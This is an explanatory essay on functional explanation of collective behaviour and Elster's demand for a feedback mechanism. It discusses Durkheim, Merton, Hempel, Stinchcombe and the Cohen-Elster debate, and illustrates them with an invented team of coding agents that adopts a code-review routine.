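# Functional explanation of collective behaviour and the demand for a feedback mechanism

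## What it means to explain a group's behaviour by its benefits

A functional explanation accounts for a pattern of behaviour by pointing to one of the pattern's own effects, usually a benefit. For example, a sociologist might claim that a village keeps up a yearly festival because the festival holds the village together, or that the state exists because it serves the ruling class. Such explanations are odd because often nobody in the group was pursuing the benefit. According to *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, the purposes in question generally belong to a society or a social group and are not the explicit purposes of any individual. Critics have found this mysterious, but social scientists have offered functional explanations since their disciplines began and continue to do so.

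Part of the trouble lies in the word "function", which people use to answer two different questions.

### Why it is there, and how it works

*How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) separates the question of why a thing is there from the question of how it works. Someone who answers the first question with a function claims that the thing is there because of something it does. Philosophers call that effect the thing's proper function, and they require that some past process copied or kept things of this kind more often because they had this effect. A role function is what a part contributes to the working of a larger system, whatever the part's history. If somebody uses a kitchen knife to tighten loose screws, tightening screws is the knife's role function in that room, but it has nothing to do with why knives exist.

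Role functions are easy to find. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, based his account on them, arguing that stating a part's function helps explain some capacity of the system that contains it. Critics answered that hearts also make a thumping noise, which doctors find useful, but no biologist would call the noise the heart's function. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Cummins replied that no objective line divides real functions from side effects. The heart is a pump relative to circulation and a noise-maker relative to the body's capacity to make sounds. This view is reasonable for how-questions, but it would fail for why-questions, since thumping does not explain why vertebrates have hearts.

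Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa use as an illustration, includes both kinds of function. Weber thought that bureaucratic government spread because it ran large armies, and later roads and railways, better than other arrangements did. He also described how it works, through hierarchy, trained officials and decisions made by calculable rules. A reader can accept that description and still doubt that bureaucracy spread because it was efficient.

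Evidence about how a practice works can rule out an explanation of why it exists more easily than it can confirm one. As Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out, if a practice fails to produce an effect, that effect cannot be the reason the practice has lasted. If the practice does produce the effect, this is only circumstantial evidence for the explanation, because plenty of things have useful effects that played no part in their history.

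### Three classic cases

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, traced the solidarity of a group partly to its rituals. In his account of mourning among Australian peoples, a death leaves the family group feeling diminished, so its members assemble. Together they wail and wound themselves, each carried along by the others, and the group presses anyone who seems indifferent to join in. Grieving together draws them closer, which makes up for some of the loss, and the mourning stops as the group recovers its strength. The mourners say that the dead person's soul demands the suffering, but Durkheim thought that people adopted this belief later, to make sense of a rite they already practised.

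*Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* reads Durkheim as claiming that the division of labour exists for the sake of solidarity, whereas Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa hold that he took care to avoid that claim. His own words favour the second reading. In *Rules for the Explanation of Social Facts*, a chapter of his 1895 book on method, Durkheim told sociologists to look separately for the cause that produces a social fact and the function it fulfils. He argued that needing a thing does not bring it into being, and that a custom can outlive its use or take on a new one without otherwise changing. Under Roman law, for example, a man's marriage to the mother gave him rights over her children, and the rule protected his property. French law kept the rule almost unchanged, but by Durkheim's day it chiefly protected the children.

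Durkheim did allow that an effect can help sustain its own cause. Punishment arises from the shared sentiments that a crime offends, and it also keeps those sentiments strong, since they would soon fade if offences went unpunished. He also argued more generally that a social fact usually has to be useful in order to last, because a useless one takes effort and gives nothing back, and a society full of such facts could not sustain itself. The account of punishment is a testable causal claim, but the general argument is much weaker. At best it shows that a society's practices cannot be mostly useless. Any particular practice still could be, and Durkheim named no mechanism that would eliminate the useless ones.

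The best-known case comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. The Hopi, a Pueblo people of Arizona, hold ceremonies to bring rain, but the ceremonies do not produce it. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) argued that calling the ceremonies superstition is name-calling and explains nothing. He proposed looking at what they do for the people who hold them. The ceremonies regularly bring the scattered members of the group together in a common activity, which may strengthen their identity as a group.

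Merton defined a manifest function as a consequence that helps a specified unit (a person, a subgroup, a whole social system) to adapt or adjust, and that the participants intended. A latent function is a consequence that also helps in this way, but that they neither intended nor recognised. He wanted to stop sociologists from confusing people's motives with the effects of what they do, since the two can vary independently. Strictly speaking, rain is not a manifest function of the rain ceremony, because the ceremony does not cause it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa use the term "phantom function" for an effect that people intend but that never happens. They also complain that Merton used "latent" loosely, for effects that were unintended, unanticipated, unofficial or merely undisclosed.

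Merton's idea of latent functions showed investigators where to look. In another of his examples, researchers at the Western Electric company spent about two and a half years studying how lighting affects factory output, and found that output rose both where they changed the lights and where they left them alone. Only later did they ask how taking part in an experiment affected the workers' relations with one another. An investigator who knew about latent functions would have asked sooner. But Merton wrote only that ceremonies "may" reinforce group identity, and he used the point to warn against concluding too quickly that a practice survives by inertia. He gave no evidence there for the further claim that the Hopi keep holding the ceremony *because* it binds them together.

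The third case concerns inequality. In "Some Principles of Stratification" (1945), the American sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore held, in outline, that some positions matter more to a society than others, and that some of these demand unusual talent. They argued that high rewards attract talented people who would otherwise do something else. On their view, unequal rewards exist because they get the important positions filled well. In a well-known reply, Tumin (1953) complained that American sociologists had explored the premises of this argument only in the most casual way.

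Davis and Moore's theory explains why a talented person would become a surgeon once surgeons are well paid, but not how surgeons came to be well paid. Somebody sets the fees, or many people do by bargaining, and none of them need have thought about what society requires. The theory does have consequences that a researcher could look for, because importance changes with circumstances. Generals matter more in war than in peace, so if rewards follow importance, generals' rewards should rise when a war begins. Even if they did, we would still need to know who raised them and why.

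### The effect comes too late

All three cases raise the same puzzle. A cause comes before its effect, but a functional explanation, taken at face value, reverses that order. If the Hopi hold a ceremony in August and feel more united in September, the unity in September did not produce the ceremony in August.

A benefit can explain the thing that produces it if somebody foresaw the benefit. Cummins describes a visitor who points at the upright piece of a sundial and asks why it is there. "Because it casts a shadow that tells the time" is a good answer, and it does not require an effect to precede its cause, because somebody put the piece there believing it would cast such a shadow. Now suppose that the upright is a chunk of masonry that fell onto a mosaic when an old building collapsed, and that the local people have told the time by it for centuries. Its function is still to tell the time,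 but that function does not explain why it is there. For Cummins, a function can explain a thing's presence only if somebody put the thing there on purpose. If he is right, latent functions cannot explain why anything is present, since by definition nobody intended them.

Repetition offers another. Ceremonies recur, and the unity that followed last year's may have helped to bring about this year's. Write X for the pattern, F for its effect, and a subscript for the occasion:

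X₁ → F₁ → X₂ → F₂ → X₃ …

Every arrow points forward in time. The effect of one performance helps cause the next, so no performance results from its own consequences. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa take this approach, and so they reject Cummins's restriction to things that people put there on purpose. The arrow from X to F, which Merton and Durkheim wrote about, is usually the easier one to establish. The explanation depends on the arrow from F to the next X, which the social theorist Jon Elster made a condition of any valid functional explanation.

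### Other patterns would have met the same need

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a separate objection in 1959, and it would apply even if the timing gave no trouble. He asked what a functional explanation would look like as a logical argument from premises to the presence of the thing. Cummins sets out Hempel's answer, which comes to this:

1. System *s* is working adequately in circumstances *c*.
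2. In those circumstances *s* works adequately only if condition *n* holds.
3. If *s* had trait *i*, then *n* would hold.
4. Therefore *s* has trait *i*.

The conclusion does not follow. Premises 1 and 2 establish that *n* holds, and by premise 3, *i* would be enough for *n*, but some other trait might be enough too. Any such trait is a functional equivalent of *i*. The mistake is affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must have rained because the street is wet and rain would wet it.

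Strengthening premise 3, so that *n* would hold *only* if *s* had trait *i*, makes the argument valid, but the new premise is usually false. Surgeons can keep blood moving with artificial pumps, for example, so circulation does not require a heart. Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, defended the stronger premise with the case of chlorophyll, which as far as anyone knew was indispensable to photosynthesis in green plants. One could also restrict the premise to normal circumstances, in which no surgeon has intervened. Cummins replies that the function of his left kidney is to clear waste from his blood, yet in normal circumstances he could do without it because he has a right one. He concludes that one can at best deduce from the fact of circulation that something circulates the blood.

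This problem is worse for societies than for vertebrates. Even if a group needs solidarity to survive, the Hopi rain ceremony is only one thing that might supply it. Punishment might also do so, on Durkheim's account, as might the division of labour. George Herbert Mead, whom Merton quotes, thought that hostility towards lawbreakers unites a community better than its most admirable humanitarian efforts do. Because solidarity has so many possible sources, the need for it cannot explain why a group holds a rain ceremony in particular.

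The need is still relevant. Drivers who share a road need a rule about which side to keep to, and that need may well explain why every country has one. It cannot explain why the rule is "left" in one country and "right" in another. To explain that, one has to know which options people tried in each country and what kept the winning one in place. A benefit may thus help to explain why a group has *some* pattern of a certain kind, but explaining which one it has requires the group's history. Hempel's objection applies to anyone who explains only why the group has some such pattern and claims to have explained why it has that particular one.

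### A team of coding agents

The same questions arise for groups whose members are not people, such as groups of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that takes actions to carry out a task, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. An agent collective is a set of these agents whose actions affect one another and jointly produce an outcome.

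Later sections will return to this invented example. A company puts several coding agents to work on one piece of software and gives them no instructions about checking changes. At first, each agent merges its own changes directly into the version that users receive. After some weeks, the agents have a routine in which the author of a change sends it to a second agent, which reads it and returns comments before the author merges it. Over the same weeks, the number of faults reaching users falls.

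The second agent catches errors that the author missed, which contributes to the software's reliability. Catching errors is therefore a role function of the review. The users and the company benefit, and they are outside the collective, so Merton's demand to specify which unit benefits already matters here.

The routine could exist for different reasons. One agent may have proposed it to catch faults, in which case the explanation is of the sundial kind and rests on what that agent expected. Or the agents may have adopted it for an unrelated reason, such as avoiding clashes between their edits, with the drop in faults as a by-product. Automatic tests on every change, or authors rereading their own work, would also have reduced faults, so the need for reliable software does not by itself explain why the agents chose review by a second agent. If the review caught no faults, we could rule out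 fault-catching as its explanation. It does catch faults in the example, but whether that explains the routine depends on whether the faults caught in one week influenced what the agents did in the next, which the example so far does not establish.

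## The feedback loop that critics demand

Elster's demand for a link from the benefit back to the pattern is the last of five conditions. He set them out in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and repeated them in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), from which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote them. In slightly plainer words, a function F explains a pattern X in a group Z if and only if:

1. F is an effect of X.
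2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The people in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. F maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

### The conditions at work

Elster thought that some functional explanations meet the demand for a feedback mechanism. Williams (2004) quotes him as having no objection to explanations of market behaviour that treat competition between firms as a kind of natural selection. The quotation appears in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, a set of student papers with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright.

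Suppose the bakeries in a town price their bread by various rules of thumb. Some owners charge three times the cost of the flour because their parents did, and this happens to suit the local market. The rule raises their profits, although none of them adopted it for that reason and they all attribute their success to the quality of their bread. The profitable bakeries open new branches that use the same rule, while others close. After twenty years most of the town's bread is priced this way, and the profits explain why, even though no owner ever understood that the rule raised them.

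The first condition excludes effects that never happen, so rain cannot explain the Hopi ceremony. The second, like Merton's definition of a function, requires the theorist to name who benefits, and "society" is too vague.

Elster thought that Marxist writers on the state often took advantage of this kind of vagueness. If a policy raised the profits of individual capitalists, they said that explained the policy. If it restrained individual capitalists, they said it served the capitalist class as a whole. If it went against the class too, they said it served Capital by making the system look legitimate. Since they could always find some beneficiary, no policy could count against the theory. Leaving the time period vague has the same effect, because a policy that hurts capitalists this year can always be said to help them in the long run. A theorist can avoid both problems by naming the group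 and the period before looking at the evidence.

Another defect of the long-run version is that a feedback loop without foresight can respond only to effects that have already happened, whereas a person can accept a loss now because she expects a larger gain later. If a bakery's pricing rule would bring large profits in ten years but bankrupts the bakery in two, competition eliminates the rule.

### Why the fifth condition is the hard one

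According to Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, Elster's main complaint was that theorists assume the feedback loop without demonstrating it. They show that a practice has a useful effect, perhaps one that nobody intended, and then conclude that the practice lasts because of that effect. But a practice can meet the first four conditions and last for some unrelated reason. If every bakery in town were equally secure whatever it charged, the pricing rule would still be profitable, but the profits would not help it spread.

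Evidence for the first condition is easily mistaken for evidence of the fifth. A student in Wright's seminar was worried by a breakfast-cereal advertisement citing research that children who eat breakfast do better at school. She pointed out that social class might account for both. Wright agreed that this was a problem, but not the one that bothered Elster. Even if breakfast does improve school results, that is a claim about the effects of breakfast. A functional explanation would have to say that children eat breakfast *because* it improves their results, and would need some process by which good results lead to more breakfasts. For example, parents might notice the improvement and insist on breakfast. Elster was willing to grant that the benefit was real, but wanted to know about the process.

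He also wanted the process described at the level of individuals. Without that, he wrote, the large Marxist claims about social structure and long-term change would remain speculation. He proposed to explain individual actions by people's intentions, and then to explain how those actions combine, with help from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Wright's reading is that sloppy functional explanations are too easy to produce, and that Elster saw describing the mechanism as the only safeguard against them.

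This demand goes further than the fifth condition, which requires only that a loop exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed with Elster about whether an investigator also has to know how the loop works, and Philip Pettit has questioned whether a loop needs to have operated at all.

### Does the benefit have to go unnoticed?

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa accept that a benefit can explain a pattern only through some process, but they call the third and fourth conditions "an enormous mistake". They see no good reason to require ignorance, and they think it very unlikely that a practice could recur for years without anyone intending or noticing what it does. Even Merton's account of the American political machine, the party organisation that traded favours for votes, concerns people who knew what their actions achieved. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa add that a hidden benefit is harder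 to refute, because a theorist can always answer the participants' denials by saying that they have a secret agenda, or one that is secret even to themselves. In their view, this is how functional explanations came to resemble conspiracy theories.

The fourth condition also excludes ordinary learning. Suppose a fisherman tries a new knot, notices that he loses fewer nets, and keeps tying it. The effect of the knot explains why he still ties it. Elster refused to count learning from rewards as a functional explanation, because the learner has to recognise at least the connection between what he did and the reward. The fisherman would have met the condition if he had kept the knot without noticing that connection, but it is hard to see why noticing it should make the explanation worse.

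Elster's definition has some merit, though. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), had defined functional explanation more broadly, as one in which the consequences of a behaviour or arrangement are essential elements of its causes. Wright pointed out that this definition includes ordinary explanations by motive. In his example, if people voted to re-elect George W. Bush in 2004 because of what his policies would do for them, Stinchcombe would call the explanation functional. Elster would call it intentional, because the voters acted on effects they *anticipated*, whereas he thinks a functional explanation depends on a pattern's *actual* effects.

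That distinction matters because the two kinds of explanation need different evidence. Expected tax cuts can explain a vote even if taxes never fall. For the bakeries, the owners' expectations are irrelevant, but the profits have to be real. Someone who confuses the two might show that people hoped for a benefit and conclude that the benefit keeps the practice going, or show that a benefit occurred and conclude that somebody planned it.

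But conditions three and four are a poor way to draw the distinction. The fisherman recognises the benefit and, by the second season, intends it as well, yet he learned to expect it because the new knot had actually saved nets. If the knot had failed, he would have gone back to the old one. A better test is whether people would keep up the practice if the benefit stopped. If they would give it up, the actual benefit is part of the explanation, whether or not they know about it, but if they would carry on because they still expected the benefit, their expectation explains the practice. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa have the stronger argument on this point, and the remaining conditions are stronger without the requirement of ignorance.

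Unrecognised benefits are still worth looking for. Stinchcombe suggested looking at arrangements for which people give erratic and unconvincing reasons, and which continue where those reasons do not apply. He thought that some unrecognised consequence was likely to be causing such arrangements. This is a reasonable place to start an investigation, but habit would produce the same pattern.

### Stinchcombe's loop

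Stinchcombe also described a working feedback loop, which has three parts: a variable that stays roughly steady, a disturbance that pushes it away from its usual level, and a structure that pushes it back. The structure grows when the variable falls. He called the variable homeostatic, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood pressure within limits.

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's account of fishing in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, fits this scheme. He reported that the islanders performed extensive magic before fishing on the open sea, which was dangerous and uncertain, but none before fishing in the calm lagoon. If the magic steadied their nerves, confidence is the homeostatic variable, danger is the disturbance and the ritual is the structure.

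A simple version of the loop needs two equations. Let H be the homeostatic variable, T the size of the disturbance and S the amount of structure:

H = H₀ − T + bS

Here H₀ is the level H would have with no disturbance and no structure, and b is the amount by which each unit of structure raises H. The second equation gives the change in the structure from one period to the next:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + a(H∗ − Hₜ)

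H∗ is the level to which the variable tends to return, so H∗ − H is the shortfall, and a is the strength of the response to it. Suppose that H starts at H∗, that a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, and that the disturbance then rises by 10 and stays there. H drops by 10 at once. In the next period the group adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 units of structure, which raise H by 0.5 × 8 = 4 and leave a shortfall of 6. The group then adds 4.8 more units, and so on:

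| Periods since the disturbance | Shortfall | Structure added so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 15.68 |
| In the long run | 0 | 20 |

Each period's shortfall is 1 − ab times the previous one, and here 1 − ab is 0.6. The structure ends 20 units higher because cancelling a disturbance of 10 takes 20 units at 0.5 each.

If a is zero and everything else is unchanged, the shortfall stays at 10 permanently. Each unit of structure would still raise H by 0.5, but the shortfall no longer causes anyone to add any. Someone who measured only how much the structure helps would get 0.5 with or without the feedback. In this model, Elster's complaint is that evidence about the benefit, b, is not evidence about the feedback, a.

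In the opposite case, a is 0.8 but b is zero, so the group adds 8 units of structure every period, forever, and H never recovers. An example would be a village that holds more rain ceremonies the longer a drought lasts. The need for rain drives the ceremonies, but they have no effect on rain that could explain the increase. So a practice can grow as a need grows without meeting that need.

Even when b is positive, the loop only partly explains the structure. If each unit of structure were twice as effective, with b equal to 1, the group would end up with only 10 more units, because it would need fewer. So the structure's effect helps determine how much of it there is. But the equations assume that the group adds this structure rather than a functional equivalent. The Trobriand fishermen, for example, might have calmed themselves by singing instead.

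To explain why they used magic, one would have to say what determines the number a. Stinchcombe thought that many social, psychological and biological processes could determine it. In one, a person's behaviour pleases other people, who reward it with status, favours or access to things they control. He concluded that functional explanations are a special case of causal explanation, no more mysterious than other causal explanations, and that researchers can test them. Williams thinks that Elster missed this point, and asks whether Stinchcombe's list of processes already supplies the mechanisms Elster wanted.

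The two are closer than this suggests. Wright suspected that most of the processes on Stinchcombe's list, once described in detail, would consist of things that individuals do. Elster could also accept every process on the list and still ask which one kept the Hopi ceremony going, because a list of possible processes does not establish that any of them operated in a particular case.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that a loop of this kind has three parts an investigator can look for. These are a goal, a monitor that compares the present situation with the goal, and an effector that acts on the difference. In a heating system, they are the temperature setting, the thermostat's sensor and the furnace. The bread market has no monitor, since nobody compares the town's bakeries with a target, so competition maintains the pricing rule by a different kind of loop. But someone who says that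 a society responds to strain by restoring order, as the American sociologist Talcott Parsons did, should be able to say who detects the strain and who acts on it.

### A working loop hides its own effect

Stinchcombe's loop is hard to detect in data because, when it works well, the outcome it maintains barely varies. Consider a house with good central heating, where the living room stays at 20 degrees while the weather outside ranges from mild to freezing. A visitor who recorded both temperatures all winter would find no relation between them and might conclude that the weather has no effect on the room. He would also find that the room is no warmer on days when the furnace burns more fuel, and might conclude that the furnace has no effect either. He could discover his mistake from the fuel bill, which rises whenever the temperature outside falls.

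The same thing happens in the numerical example. Suppose two groups differ only in that one has long faced the extra disturbance of 10. Both have the same H, so comparing outcomes suggests that the disturbance is harmless, but the disturbed group has 20 more units of structure. An early comparison is even more misleading, because after one period the disturbed group has 8 more units of structure and an H that is lower by 6. It looks as if the structure does harm, much as hospitals look dangerous to someone who notices only that the people in them are ill.

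A researcher who suspects a loop should look for a disturbance's effect on the structure rather than on the outcome. Malinowski's report does this by comparing how much magic the islanders used in dangerous and safe waters. The comparison would be informative even if the fishermen were equally calm in both.

However, a link between disturbance and structure does not prove that there is a feedback loop. A furnace connected to a thermometer outside the house would also burn more fuel in cold weather, without responding to the temperature of the room. Similarly, the islanders might have performed magic before dangerous trips because custom required it, whether or not it calmed anyone. To test for a loop, one has to change the outcome while leaving the disturbance alone, for instance by warming the room with a separate heater and seeing whether the furnace cuts back. Measuring how much the furnace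 warms the room requires a different experiment. As Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note, something outside the system has to turn the furnace on and off at random.

### The code-review routine

In the coding agents example, the review routine meets the first condition because it keeps faults from reaching users. Whether it meets the second depends on which group we choose. The users and the company benefit, and the agents may too, in the limited sense that they spend less time on repairs and finish more tasks.

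The choice of beneficiary matters because Elster's loop has to pass through the group that benefits. If that group is the company, the loop might run through a manager who sees fault reports fall and leaves the agents' arrangement alone. If it is the agents, having fewer faults has to change what they do next.

Whether the third condition holds depends on how the routine began and what the agents now use it for. The company could search the agents' messages for a proposal to review changes "in order to catch bugs". That would be good evidence of an intention, although the reasons an agent writes down may not be what produced its behaviour. The fourth condition almost certainly fails if the group is the company, since companies count faults and would soon connect the drop with the reviews. On Elster's definition, that alone would rule out a functional explanation, even if the manager keeps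 the routine only because it works. This is a good reason to drop the fourth condition.

The fifth condition is still open, and at least three different stories fit what the company has seen so far:

- The agents keep a shared file of notes. After a week with many reviews, the notes record fewer urgent repairs, and agents that read them the following week ask for more reviews. There is a loop, and it works because the agents recognise the benefit.
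- Faulty changes are the ones the agents later undo. Reviewed changes therefore survive more often, together with their review comments, and an agent starting a new task copies the way that surviving changes were made. This is also a loop, and it could meet all five of Elster's conditions, since no agent has to know that reviews prevent faults.
- Each agent sees last week's messages, finds requests for review in them, and sends similar requests. It would do the same if the reviews had never caught anything. The reviews are useful, but their usefulness does not keep them going.

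In the third story a is zero. No amount of evidence about the faults that reviewers catch would distinguish this story from the other two, and neither would a simple plot of reviews against faults. Suppose the company gives the agents harder work, which produces more errors. If the agents respond to faults by reviewing more, the number of faults reaching users may soon return to its old level, and the extra reviews will seem to have achieved nothing. The company would learn more by checking whether reviews increased after the work became harder. If reviews did not increase and faults stayed high, that would count against a loop of Stinchcombe's kind. If reviews did increase, the company would still have to find out whether the agents were responding to the faults or to the harder work.

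## Whether the mechanism has to be known

Cohen agreed with Elster that some process must connect a benefit with the pattern it explains, but he denied that anyone has to know the process before offering the explanation. Roemer (1986) printed chapters by the two men one after the other in *Analytical Marxism*. In Roemer's view, they agreed that it was important to trace historical change to the rational behaviour of individuals, but disagreed about whether one has to understand how that works before claiming to have explained an event.

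Cohen was defending Marx's theory of history, which held that a society's productive forces (its labour power, tools and technical knowledge) explain its economic structure, meaning who controls those forces. But economic structures also strongly affect productive forces. Cohen reconciled the two claims by reading the theory functionally, so that a society has its economic structure because that structure gives its productive forces the most room to develop. If such an explanation needed a detailed mechanism, much of the theory could not be defended until someone supplied one.

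### Cohen's consequence laws

Cohen's main example is an industry in which small workshops give way to large factories, which produce more cheaply. Suppose a historian finds that factories grow where growth would cut costs and stay small where it would not. Cohen thinks she may reasonably conclude that they grow *because* growth cuts costs. She knows that something favoured large factories because they produced more cheaply, even if she has no idea what it was.

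Cohen called the generalisation behind such an explanation a consequence law. Rendueles (2006), in *Explicación funcional y sociología popular*, writes its form as

(E → F) → E

where E is the pattern and F is its effect. In the Hopi case, the law would be that if a rain dance would increase the group's cohesion, the group holds a rain dance.

The inner arrow has to mean that E *would* bring about F if it occurred, which may be true of one group and false of another even if neither has ever danced. If it were the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, E → F would be true whenever E did not occur. The law would then be true exactly when E occurred, so it would amount to the claim that E always happens.

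This reading also removes the puzzle about timing. On Cohen's account, the group holds a ceremony in August because it was already disposed to be united by one, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The unity that follows in September does not explain the ceremony.

A consequence law claims more than that a practice is useful. Cohen imagines ten communities, each close to collapse because it has no religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, and the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion and got one, but its members converted because they liked the prophet's looks. Cohen complained that Merton tended to overlook this distinction. Merton had found a function in the lighting experiments at Western Electric, but that function could not help explain why the experiments took place.

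Cohen argued that evidence could support a consequence law even if nobody knew the mechanism, and he pointed to biology before Darwin. Hollow bones help birds to fly, and living things in general have features that suit the way they live. He thought that naturalists could reasonably infer that these features were there because they were useful, long before anyone knew how usefulness could have that result. On this view, as Rendueles explains, Lamarck's mistake was to propose a mechanism too early. Similarly, a person who knows no genetics can see that insects keep developing resistance to the pesticides farmers use on them, and conclude that they develop it because it protects them. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can still be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it.

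These examples show that people can know that one thing explains another without knowing how. But these are unusually favourable cases. Naturalists had thousands of species to compare, and Cohen admitted that social scientists may never have found a case of adaptation as clear as the biological ones.

He called the missing account of the mechanism an elaboration, and he described several kinds that are all compatible with the same consequence law. The managers may have seen that large factories would be cheaper. Or some firms may have expanded for prestige and then outcompeted the rest. A practice might also adapt through use, as Lamarck thought that chewing could sharpen an animal's teeth, or people might respond to a benefit without admitting it to themselves. These processes can combine, for example when competition gradually moves an industry towards large factories until its managers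 notice the advantage and start to pursue it.

### Elster's third factor

Elster objected that a consequence law can be true without explaining anything. His example draws on the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the subjects of ancient rulers accepted their position through dissonance reduction, the tendency to adjust one's beliefs to make an unpleasant situation easier to bear. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, though they could have kept power by force without it. It arose only where inequality was severe, which was also where it was useful. Moderate inequality led neither to resignation nor to revolt. So resignation occurred whenever it would be useful to the rulers, but its usefulness did not explain why it occurred, since severe inequality explained both.

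He added a second case, in which the law is not a coincidence. Suppose, contrary to what Elster believed, that the rulers could have persuaded their subjects to submit, and would have done so whenever the subjects were unwilling. The usefulness of resignation would then guarantee that it occurred. But where the subjects had already resigned themselves, the rulers did not need to persuade them, and the rulers' interests did not produce the resignation.

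Cohen's chapter in Roemer's collection, which dates from 1978, outlines a reply to the third-factor objection. People often commit the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another merely because it came first, but this does not discredit causal explanation. Mistaking a useful effect for an explanatory one is also common, and it does not discredit functional explanation either. Cohen agreed that an investigator should be cautious until someone supplies the fuller story, but he thought this applied equally to other kinds of explanation.

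Cohen's reply is sound as far as it goes, because an investigator can sometimes rule out a third factor without finding the mechanism. To do so, she needs a case where the third factor is present but the benefit is absent. In the ancient example, this might be a very unequal city with a garrison so strong that the rulers gained nothing from their subjects' resignation. If people there resigned themselves as readily as elsewhere, the usefulness of resignation was irrelevant to explaining it.

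A company with forty teams of coding agents could create such a case. Suppose the review routine appears in exactly those teams where it would reduce faults. This looks like a consequence law. But agents that edit the same files often break one another's work, which makes review useful, and they also exchange more messages, which may spread requests for review. To tell whether usefulness or messaging explains the routine, the company could have some teams work on shared files but give them automatic tests that catch every fault a reviewer would catch. If the routine is as common in those teams as in teams that share files without the tests, its usefulness probably does not explain it. If the routine is much rarer, its usefulness probably matters, even if the company still cannot say how.

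Historians can rarely do anything of the kind, and by 1986 Elster's case rested mainly on practical objections. He conceded that Cohen's proposal was "hard to fault" in principle. But the rise of capitalism, for example, seems to be the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it. It is also hard to tell when capitalism first became the best arrangement for developing the productive forces, or when it will stop being so. Elster thought researchers would do better to look for a mechanism than for more instances of the law.

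Elster thought a social scientist needs more than a general idea of the mechanism, even though a biologist can cite natural selection without knowing the details. The surroundings to which institutions adapt usually change faster than the institutions do, and a process without foresight cannot anticipate those changes. This is a good reason to doubt that institutions in general are well adapted, but it has less force where a practice adjusts quickly and its surroundings are stable.

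Elster also stopped believing that a functional explanation can be improved only by producing the whole feedback loop. His counterexample was a law that upward social mobility occurs whenever it would make a regime more prosperous. In his imagined case, mobility brings able people into the ruling class, and the regime prospers. Prosperity makes the regime legitimate, so people want to rise within it rather than overthrow it. Prosperity also creates openings for them, and desire and opportunity together lead to more mobility. Someone who knows only the law can strengthen the explanation by discovering that prosperity brings legitimacy and openings, even before learning how legitimacy leads back to mobility.

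So knowledge of a mechanism comes in degrees, and each link that an investigator adds leaves less room for a third factor. Once the last link is known, the explanation is an ordinary causal one, which is why Elster called functional explanation second-best. He still thought that looking for the full feedback loop was the only workable research strategy. Rendueles thinks Elster and Cohen were close to agreement by this stage, since Cohen accepted that there must be some mechanism. Rendueles also shares Elster's worry that people will use consequence laws as an excuse not to look for it.

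Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* (1993), thought that Elster had the better theory of explanation but had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For Elster, to explain something is to trace the causes that produced it, while for Cohen it is to bring it under a law. Schwartz argued that Cohen's conception cannot account adequately for functional explanation and that Elster's offers a better defence of it. The ancient example shows the appeal of this view. The same law could hold whether or not resignation arose partly because it was useful, so the law does not settle whether its usefulness explains it. That depends on whether a causal chain runs from the usefulness to the resignation.

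On this view, the causal chain is the explanation, and a consequence law is evidence for it. Cohen's practical point still holds, because we can have good evidence that a chain exists without being able to describe it. Quine, whom Rendueles quotes, made a similar point about dispositions. We call a dry lump of sugar soluble because we suppose it has the same structure as lumps that have dissolved, and we can suppose this without knowing what the structure is.

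### What kind of evidence is enough

If a functional explanation is a causal claim, the ordinary methods for testing causal claims may be enough. Kincaid (1990), in *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, argued that researchers can confirm functional hypotheses, and that much functionalism is bad science because of how it is practised, not because of a flaw in principle. On this approach, "the festival persists because of its effects" needs the same sort of evidence as "smoking causes lung cancer". Researchers had strong evidence about smoking well before they understood in detail how it damages cells, because they compared smokers with non-smokers and ruled out other causes.

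Daniel Steel, in *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* (2005), replied that functional claims do pose a special problem because they are connected with second-order causal claims, which are claims about what a causal relation itself causes. The claim about smoking relates smoking to cancer, whereas "the festival persists because it unites the village" relates the festival's persistence to a causal relation, the one between the festival and unity.

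A hypothetical case shows why this is harder to test. An anthropologist has long records from forty villages that hold festivals, and she wants to know whether festivals last longer where they unite people. She cannot just pick out the united villages, because some would have been united anyway. So in each village she compares ordinary years with years when bad weather cancelled the festival. She finds that festivals increase unity in twenty villages and have no effect in the other twenty. Thirty years later, sixteen of the twenty festivals that increased unity survive, compared with six of the other twenty. She had to estimate forty causal effects to make this one comparison, and a third factor could still explain the result. For example, a festival might unite people only where the village can afford to feed everyone, and the same wealth might pay for the next festival.

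Steel argued that mechanisms can resolve the difficulty. Suppose the anthropologist discovers that people who feel close to their neighbours give more to the festival fund. She can now test two ordinary causal claims, that the festival increases unity and that unity increases donations. To test the second, she could check whether donations also rise when something else brings people together, such as fighting a flood. If both claims hold, and the donations pay for the next festival, she no longer depends on the comparison between villages.

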